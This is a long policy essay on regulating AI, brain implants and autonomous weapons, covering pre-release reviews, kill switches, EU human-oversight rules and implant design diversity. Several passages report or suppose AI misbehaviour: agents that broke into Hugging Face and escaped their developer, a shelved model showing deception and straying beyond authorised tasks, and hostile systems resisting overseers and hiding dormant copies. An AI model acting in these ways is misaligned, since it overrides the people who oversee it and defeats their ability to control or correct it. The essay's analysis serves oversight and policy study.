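At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes, as does the Center for American Progress, that the result works as one in practice. Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

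A company that has watched officials take a rival's product off the market will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. The arrangement therefore gives the government more influence than California's fines do, and lets officials act before the public can use a model. But a developer under a statutory licence could read the criteria, ask for reasons and appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company or look for the right dangers.

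Pre-release checks also miss what developers do with a model before releasing it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased system, more capable than anything OpenAI was selling. A review just before its release would have come too late to prevent the attack. The FDA avoids this problem with brain implants by requiring approval before a company tests one on people. A similar licence for AI would have to cover dangerous tests inside the laboratory. SB 53 takes a small step toward this by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

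### Whether the rules change what developers do

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

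This is real evidence that a company will give up some sales to meet a safety standard, but the standard was OpenAI's own, so it is weak evidence that law made the difference. Several states were investigating the company at the time, which may have made it more cautious, but it also had a commercial motive, because customers have little use for a model that deceives them. The sacrifice was also modest, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

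SB 53 gives such standards some legal force. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. This rewards vague promises, since a company can't be fined for breaking a commitment it never made. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they approached certain dangers. A minimum standard set by the state would prevent that, but officials would first have to know what standard was sufficient.

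Outside reviewers do not know this yet either. In October, the research group METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that people did not want. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

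The review is a good reason to give auditors access to confidential material. Anthropic showed METR examples that it had left out of the public version of its report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published documents, which are most of what California guarantees the public, would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The Illinois audits could make such access routine, including at companies that would never invite a reviewer in.

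Audits would still have limits. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, the finding no longer applies once a more capable model arrives. Models are improving at cyberattack so quickly that a yearly audit could be badly out of date before the next one. Auditors also cannot confirm that a model's goals are safe if nobody can reliably measure them, and a legally required certificate of safe goals might then mean very little.

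### Stopping a system in an emergency

If prevention fails, a government may want to switch a system off. The kill switch amendment that Sobel supported would change a cyber security bill to let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort, during what ControlAI calls "AI security and operational emergencies". More than ten MPs from several parties support it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, helps to show when such a power would work by distinguishing accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from cases where a system deliberately resists its overseers. Accidents need circuit-breakers, automatic mechanisms like those that halt a stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. Responding to a hostile system requires increasingly severe measures, up to cutting off the electricity. Such a system could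 leave dormant copies of itself on other computers, so officials would have to remove the threat before restoring normal service.

A ministerial order is too slow for many accidents. The agents in July took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, and OpenAI did not publicly identify them as its own until ten days after the break-in. An order would also do little against agents running on computers abroad, as the British government objected. The power would be most useful if a dangerous system were running in Britain and its owner could not or would not stop it.

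A minister might also delay a shutdown until it was too late, for fear of disrupting essential services. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the damage from a shutdown, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people can cope with it. They could learn from regular exercises which data centres they can safely turn off, and Parliament could require these exercises before an emergency.

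### The case for subsidies

All these rules assume that developers know how to make their systems safe and only need a reason to do it. METR's review suggests that developers do not yet know how to do this for the most serious risks. A fine can make a company use an existing safety method but may not be enough to make anyone invent a better one.

Companies will invest too little in safety research if their rivals can copy the results. Suppose a new way of detecting deception would cost $500 million to develop and would save each of five companies $200 million in expected losses. The method would be worth $1 billion to them together, but no company would pay for it alone. A government grant could cover the difference, or the companies could share the cost if competition law allowed it. The public would also benefit, which strengthens the case for a subsidy.

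McGinnis made a similar proposal in 2010, and governments have taken small first steps towards it. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of just over £15 million for alignment research. Such programmes risk paying companies for work they would have done anyway, or helping them build more capable models. Grants to universities and independent laboratories would reduce the first risk, but their researchers often cannot study the most advanced systems without the developer's permission. A disclosure law could require developers to give them access, so that public money could pay for testing the models that most need it.

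## Does a legal duty of human oversight give people control?

Tests before release cannot reveal everything a system will do in use, so legislators also want a person to watch it while it works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known rule of this kind, tries to secure operational control by requiring that people can understand, override and stop certain AI systems. But it is much easier for a law to give people these powers than to make them use them at the right moment.

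### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, and others have sensitive uses, such as choosing job candidates or deciding who gets credit. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, more than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which in plain words requires the following:

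| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | Safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting; the provider builds them in, identifies ones for the deployer to adopt, or does both |
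| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to notice when it goes wrong |
| 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to ignore or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
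| 5 | Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities |

Nobody has to comply yet with Article 14, the EU AI Act's human oversight duty. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them six days before that date. Article 14 will now apply to sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

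Article 14 also doesn't cover much of what worries people about advanced AI. An agent that does research inside its developer's laboratory is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, so the article would probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped in July. A provider can also decide for itself that a system with a sensitive use poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system can still determine the decision because of automation bias.

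Clause 4(b) will be particularly hard to enforce. One wrong approval could be an ordinary mistake, so a regulator would need evidence from many decisions, or an expert to examine the time stamps for signs of inattention. People may also disagree about which decision was right. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's success rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the provider's fairness standard of 80 per cent. With so few candidates, an employer could reasonably consider the result fair. If the reviewer approves it, an outsider cannot easily tell whether she used her judgement or just trusted the machine.

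### The older right in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has dealt with a similar problem since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, which regulates how companies build a system, Article 22 gives a right to the person whose loan or job is at stake.

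Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to evade it by paying an employee to approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender's staff formally decided who got a loan, but the court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

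The court's test is better than asking whether a person took part, because it depends on what determined the outcome. It is still hard to apply, because an outsider can almost never prove that a human really made a particular decision. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The EU's Parliament and Council were still negotiating these changes in July 2026.

### Why errors get past a careful reviewer

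An overseer needs information about the system and the case, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to overrule the system, and a motive to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act provides mainly for information. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". Neither article mentions time or motive, although a court might decide that "support" includes a reasonable workload.

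The time a reviewer has for each decision matters more than it may seem. Suppose a bank employee reviews 960 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 30 seconds. Suppose also that the system is right 98 per cent of the time, so about 19 of the recommendations are wrong. If at that speed she doubts 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones, she will doubt roughly 6 wrong recommendations and 47 right ones.

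If she overrules the system every time she has a doubt, she will correct 6 mistakes and make 47 new ones, leaving the bank with 60 wrong decisions instead of 19. If she spends ten minutes investigating each doubt, she will need almost nine extra hours. Even if she is neither lazy nor biased, she will make the fewest mistakes in the time she has by approving everything, which lets all 19 errors through.

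A more accurate system would give her even less reason to trust her doubts. If it were right 99.8 per cent of the time, it would make only about two errors a day, and nearly 99 per cent of her doubts would be mistaken. Those errors are acceptable if they are small, but not if one could cause a disaster.

### What the evidence shows

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected. He also argued that the policies could do harm, because a promise of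 oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. He wanted agencies to produce evidence, before using an algorithm, that their overseers could do the job.

The EU's own Joint Research Centre later tested overseers in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was designed to be fair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) found that participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

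In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that the problem was partly motive, which a better screen or longer training might not solve. The experiment is a good test of Article 14's approach because the participants were professionals in two of the fields the Act treats as high-risk. However, they were not making real decisions, and might have been more careful if they had been.

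Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

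Oversight worked better at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports to investigate with the help of a computer-generated risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, probably because they noticed that it did not fit what they knew from the call and the family's records. The bank employee has no such independent information and no time to look for it.

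A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, helps to explain these mixed results. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review may therefore lower average accuracy as AI improves. A legislature could still want human review as protection against rare disasters, but would then have to judge overseers by whether they catch those disasters, which few of the experiments measured.

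#### Supervising agents

An agent takes many steps towards a goal, so its supervisor has to judge a whole course of action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using AI agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how far people could intervene at each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people were too ready to trust a plan that merely looked plausible.

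Usage records show that people stop checking every step as they gain experience with an AI agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped routinely approving actions and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, but the data do not show how many harmful actions they missed.

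The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted about once every ten seconds, day and night. Even a supervisor watching continuously could not have considered each action carefully before approving it. To control agents that fast, people need automatic limits on what the agents can reach, and alarms that alert them to the few suspicious actions.

### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system has an accident, the person nearest to it can end up taking the blame even if they had little control over what happened. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

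In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

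The driver was clearly at fault. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a usually reliable machine for hours and then react within seconds. Research on aircraft automation had shown long before that people are bad at this. A law that requires an overseer but doesn't regulate how the job is designed can therefore make a company look safer and give it someone to blame.

Blame can also motivate overseers to be more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report an experiment in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid. That is a good reason to hold overseers accountable if they have the time and information to do better. For the bank employee with 30 seconds per case, more accountability would mostly cause anxiety or unnecessary refusals.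 Laux and Ruschemeier warn about such overcorrection, which can also violate the rights of people who should have got the loan or the job.

The more promising reply is to redesign the work. Suppose the bank's system sends the employee only the 48 cases with the lowest confidence scores, so she has ten minutes for each. If those cases contain half of the 19 errors and she catches nine-tenths of the errors she is sent, she will correct about nine a day instead of none. Nobody will review the other cases, but the errors in them were already going uncorrected. The bank could also insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations to check whether she is paying attention.

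Legislators could encourage this by requiring deployers to publish how many cases each reviewer handles and how often reviewers miss planted errors. They could also make the deployer, not the reviewer, liable when the workload makes careful review impossible. These measures would improve human control much more than another warning about automation bias. But they depend on the system detecting when it is likely to be wrong. It is reasonable to hope that a loan model can do this, but an AI system that was deceiving its overseers would withhold the evidence from them.

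### Autonomous weapons

Human oversight is hardest in war, where a delay can be fatal. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down a missile, and an enemy can jam the radio link that an operator would use to intervene. The AI Act does not require oversight in these cases because it exempts military systems.

Campaigners say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but no treaty defines the phrase. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without such control, and treats users' practical understanding of how the system works as a key part of that control. The most detailed official attempt at a definition was the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

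Since nobody approves each attack by an autonomous weapon, control has to come mainly from limits that people set in advance. The draft therefore asked states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example by learning during the operation. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself. A human would also have to assess whether its use was legal.

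This approach avoids the bank employee's problem, because a commander makes one considered decision instead of hundreds of hurried ones. If a drone can attack only tanks, in an empty valley, for one hour, the commander can predict fairly well what it will do. A larger area or a longer mission makes this harder, because civilians may arrive or a tank's crew may try to surrender. The limits on target, area and time therefore matter more than whether a human formally authorised the mission.

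The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants stricter limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would be clearer than a general duty of control. A tank is a military object wherever it is, but whether a soldier can lawfully be shot may depend on whether he is wounded or surrendering, which a machine could easily get wrong.

The experts adopted a weaker text in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version still affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law, but it no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These omissions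 are serious because a commander cannot set sensible limits for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Governments also disagree about what the remaining words require. According to United Nations transcripts, Greece accepted the new phrase "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, while Turkey said the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that each state should decide the forms and methods of control. Under Russia's approach, a government could meet the requirement with almost any procedure it chose to call control.

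On 21 November 2026 the convention's member states agreed in Geneva to start developing rules and allowed two years for the work, but they left open whether the rules would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty without the objectors, as supporters of a landmine ban did, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

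National law could take effect sooner. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require realistic tests and clear procedures for trained operators to override or shut down high-risk military AI. A senior defence official would have to approve each application in writing before the armed forces used it. This partly answers Elish's objection, because someone with the power to refuse the system would share responsibility with the operator who has to use it. The Defense Department would normally have to notify Congress at least 15 days before first using a new category of such systems, but in extraordinary circumstances it could do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

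## Who controls an implant, and would diverse designs make it safer?

Unlike the machines that a commander or a bank employee oversees, an implant is inside its user's body. But its maker may control the software and spare parts, and the state decides whether anyone can sell it. Karchevskyi and colleagues would regulate such devices instead of banning them, mainly by requiring many independent designs. Implants are a good test of that approach because patients have already lost control of some legal ones.

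### Brain implants in late 2026

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators approved the NEO system, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026, making it the first implanted interface in the world to be approved for sale. Surgeons place its electrodes on the membrane that covers the brain, not in the brain tissue. When a paralysed patient thinks about moving a hand, the system sends a command to a robotic glove. Doctors tested it on 32 patients before approval, as China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports, and implanted the first commercial one on 13 July.

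By mid-November doctors had written only 12 commercial prescriptions for it. Hong Bo, chief scientist at the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, told reporters that about 120 people in China had some kind of brain-computer interface and had lived with it for more than a month, according to the Chinese news site The Paper. Most received theirs in trials. A little over thirty more people have Neuralink implants.

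Probably a few hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain-computer interface, though the total depends on what one counts. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 recipients in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with broader criteria that found 214. A third review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, identified 80. Fewer than a fifth of the 112 studies it examined measured clinical outcomes, so researchers know more about how well the devices decode signals than about how much they improve patients' lives.

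Older types of implant are far more common. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, and well over 100,000 have deep brain stimulators, mostly for Parkinson's disease. Nearly everyone with a device in the brain has it as treatment, so a ban on brain implants would almost entirely affect patients. For now, "regulate, do not prohibit" is clearly the better policy, but it does not specify what the regulations should require.

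### Losing control of a device in the body

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people had one when the company, short of money, began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Any implant can break, and Barbara Campbell's beeped and shut down after four years while she was changing trains in the New York subway, according to an excerpt published by Science Friday. Once the company stopped supporting the Argus II, users whose equipment broke could not get it replaced.

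These patients still owned their implants and could keep them, but only Second Sight could maintain the system. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Anders Sandberg asked what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. The question is awkward for his own account of morphological freedom, which is only a right against interference. If a blind woman's implant stops working, that right doesn't entitle her to the technician and spare part she needs.

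Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost a brain implant that warned her of seizures. Before she joined the trial of the device, she could not go to the supermarket alone, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. The warnings let her take medicine in time, and she came to feel that the device was part of her. The company behind the trial ran out of money, and in 2013 surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, describe a lasting break in her sense of agency and argue that the removal may have infringed her rights.

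A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent to remove an implant, so Leggett had some legal protection. But a patient who refuses removal may be left with an ageing device in her head that nobody will service. A post on a BMJ blog explains that trial agreements do not usually cover maintenance after the trial, so patients may have to accept removal. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, call this a regulatory gap in what sponsors and researchers owe patients after a trial.

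The stakes are higher for people who cannot speak or move. Xing and colleagues describe a participant in Utrecht, the Netherlands, who used a brain implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it eventually became unreliable, although engineers found no technical fault, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation. Even a well-supported device can stop working for its user, and Xing and colleagues want doctors to record an effective fallback before implanting one.

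#### Control by an intruder

Many implants have a radio link so that doctors can read their data and change their settings without surgery. In 2008 American researchers showed in a laboratory that an outsider at close range could read private data from a common heart defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. Other researchers later found weaknesses in the wireless links of insulin pumps and brain stimulators. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update to fix security flaws in about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, though it knew of no attack on any patient.

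Security and operational control conflict in an emergency. If a patient arrives unconscious at an unfamiliar hospital, doctors may need to reprogram or stop her implant at once, but any method that gives an unknown doctor access without the patient's help could also give an attacker access. A requirement for a stop button, like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, would have to specify who can use it.

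Since 2023, American law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to have plans for finding and fixing security flaws. But if a maker goes out of business, there may be nobody left to fix flaws in the implants its patients still have.

### Rights over brain data

Legislators have paid more attention to the information a device collects. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to specially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that measures brain signals through the scalp. The company stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying for a better licence, so he sued.

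In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete a user's brain data and told health and customs authorities to examine the product. Emotiv had argued that it kept only anonymised data for research. The court held that the company needed specific consent for that research, beyond the user's consent to use the product. The ruling was a victory for personal control, because a user made a foreign company delete recordings of his brain. But he could take off the headset in seconds, and deletion would be a poor remedy for someone whose implant needs the company's records of her brain signals to work.

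Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado requires consent, but its definition covers only data that someone uses or intends to use to identify a person. It therefore leaves out a company that uses neural data to infer the mood of a customer it has already identified. California's law has no such condition, but it mainly lets people limit how businesses use the data, and it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A company could therefore estimate the same customer's mood from her typing or her face, and the estimate would not count as neural data.

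UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and warns about employers who monitor workers' brains. The recommendation gives governments a common model, but it is not legally binding.

China is moving towards pooling such data. According to The Paper, a conference in early December 2026 was to launch work on a national centre for brain-signal data, with main sites in Shanghai and Beijing. Hong said that isolated data and a lack of standards were holding the technology back. Larger collections would help engineers build better decoders and notice rare faults. Patients' personal control will depend on whether they can refuse to contribute, or withdraw their records later, without losing the use of their implants.

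These data rules control what a company learns from a device, so none of them would have helped Leggett or the Argus II users, who needed the device itself.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) often prevents patients from suing the maker of an implant that injures them. A Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening one of Charles Riegel's arteries. Riegel sued under New York law, claiming that the catheter's design and label were defective. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review, and a 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that damages claims like Riegel's impose such requirements.

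Under the decision, a patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal rule and state law imposes the same duty, for example if a factory departed from the approved design. The decision also does not protect the makers of most devices that reached the market through a quicker process, which mainly checks that a device resembles an existing product. But a new kind of brain implant would probably need premarket approval. If Neuralink obtained it, a patient usually could not sue on the ground that a different electrode would have prevented her injury.

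The Court's majority reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient and not the people a device has helped, so the FDA is better placed to weigh harms against benefits. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, doubted that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedies in a law intended to protect them. The majority's argument is fairly strong for a catheter that thousands of people have used but much weaker for brain implants, because the FDA would have to decide on evidence from few patients, and some faults appear only after years. Liability would give the maker a reason to keep looking for faults after approval, and *Riegel* removes much of that reason.

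Licensing therefore weakens liability here. Congress could restore it by amending the 1976 statute, perhaps only for faults that the FDA could not have known about. Liability would still be of little use against a bankrupt company, such as the one that ran Leggett's trial.

Regulators could fill that gap by making companies set money aside for maintenance before they implant anything. Suppose that support for a retinal implant costs $3,000 a year for 15 years. A fund for 350 patients would need about $16 million, or $45,000 per patient, for a device that sold for roughly $150,000. Companies could also deposit their designs and software with an independent body, which would release them to another engineer if the company failed. This would address what went wrong with the Argus II. It would also make implants more expensive and drive some small companies out of the market. A blind person might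 reasonably prefer an implant without guaranteed support to no implant.

### A special legal status for enhanced people

Karchevskyi and colleagues give only a couple of sentences to the legal status of technologically enhanced people. They consider the problem fairly simple and say legislators could add aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the criminal law, and restrict enhanced people from certain positions or work.

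A court should treat a man more leniently if someone hacked his implant and caused him to hurt another person, though existing law on involuntary acts might already excuse him. Treating the use of an implant as an aggravating circumstance is harder to justify. If a fraudster uses a memory implant to recall his victims' account numbers, they lose no more than if he had written the numbers down. A heavier sentence would repeat the mistake that Karchevskyi and colleagues criticise in Ukraine's clause on computer fraud, which punishes people for the tool they used.

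Restrictions on work are riskier still. The same article warns that people with implants may face discrimination in public places, on transport and in politics, and that unenhanced people may face it in the job market. A law that kept "enhanced" people out of a profession to protect unenhanced workers could itself lead to discrimination against people with implants. As long as most people with brain implants are disabled, it might also exclude people whom disability law protects. A rule about a specific danger would be better, such as one forbidding anyone to bring a recording device into a secret meeting, whether carried or implanted.

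### Would many designs prevent an epidemic?

Karchevskyi and colleagues worry most about one failure or attack that disables everyone's implants at once. They propose that the law require implants to be diverse in the same way as the backup systems in a nuclear reactor or an airliner. Different teams build several systems for the same job, using different components, so that one mistake does not disable them all. With the same diversity in implants, they argue, an epidemic of failures would be "simply impossible".

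The engineering principle behind diverse designs is sound. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. It carried a backup for its guidance unit, but both units ran the same software, and the same error shut them down within a fraction of a second of each other. A backup with different software might have saved the rocket.

But an airliner has all its backups on board, whereas a patient usually has one implant. Suppose a million people have the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw disables all of them. If half of those people had a second design with the same risk, and the two designs failed independently, the chance of everyone losing the use of their implant in a given year would fall to 0.01 per cent. But the chance of at least half a million people losing it would rise to almost 2 per cent. In either case, an average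 of 10,000 people a year would lose the use of their implants.

Diversity therefore makes the largest disaster less likely without making any individual safer. This still helps, because hospitals could cope better with half a million emergencies than with a million. Karchevskyi and colleagues add that alternatives would always be available, but someone whose implant has failed would need another brain operation to use one. An alternative would help only if the patient could wait that long for treatment and surgeons could safely replace the device.

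#### Twenty-seven programs

The 0.01 per cent figure also depends on failures being independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on one million test cases.

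The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed about 700 times in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 130 times. They did so 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Separate teams had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, though the mistakes were sometimes quite different.

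The experiment used students and one fairly small program, so the tenfold excess does not carry over to implants. But it does show that separate development cannot guarantee independence, which is enough to refute the claim of impossibility.

Diversity still helped a great deal. In a companion paper, Knight and Leveson combined the programs in groups of three that decided by majority vote. The average group failed about 37 times in a million, roughly 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have been far too confident in the system's reliability, but would still have been right to use three programs.

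The same holds for the two implants. If each fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both fail with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1 per cent and a correlation of only 0.1, the probability that both fail is about 0.11 per cent, which is about eleven times the probability for independent designs but about a ninth of the probability that a single implant fails.

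#### What a diversity rule would have to cover

Implants from different companies can share parts that patients never hear about. In 2020 the FDA warned of flaws in the Bluetooth software of chips from at least seven manufacturers. Device makers might have used these chips in pacemakers, stimulators and insulin pumps. Two rival implants with the same radio chip can be vulnerable to the same attack. A useful rule would therefore require companies to tell the regulator which chips, software and remote servers their implants rely on, and would limit how many implants could depend on any one of them.

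Diversity also slows learning about safety. If none of 120 patients with one device has had a particular complication, doctors can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 2.5 per cent of users. If those patients are instead split equally among six devices, doctors can be equally confident only that it affects fewer than about 14 per cent of each device's users. Xing and colleagues already find it hard to compare implants because the groups are small and researchers record harm differently. If many companies split a small market, more of them would also fail as Second Sight did.

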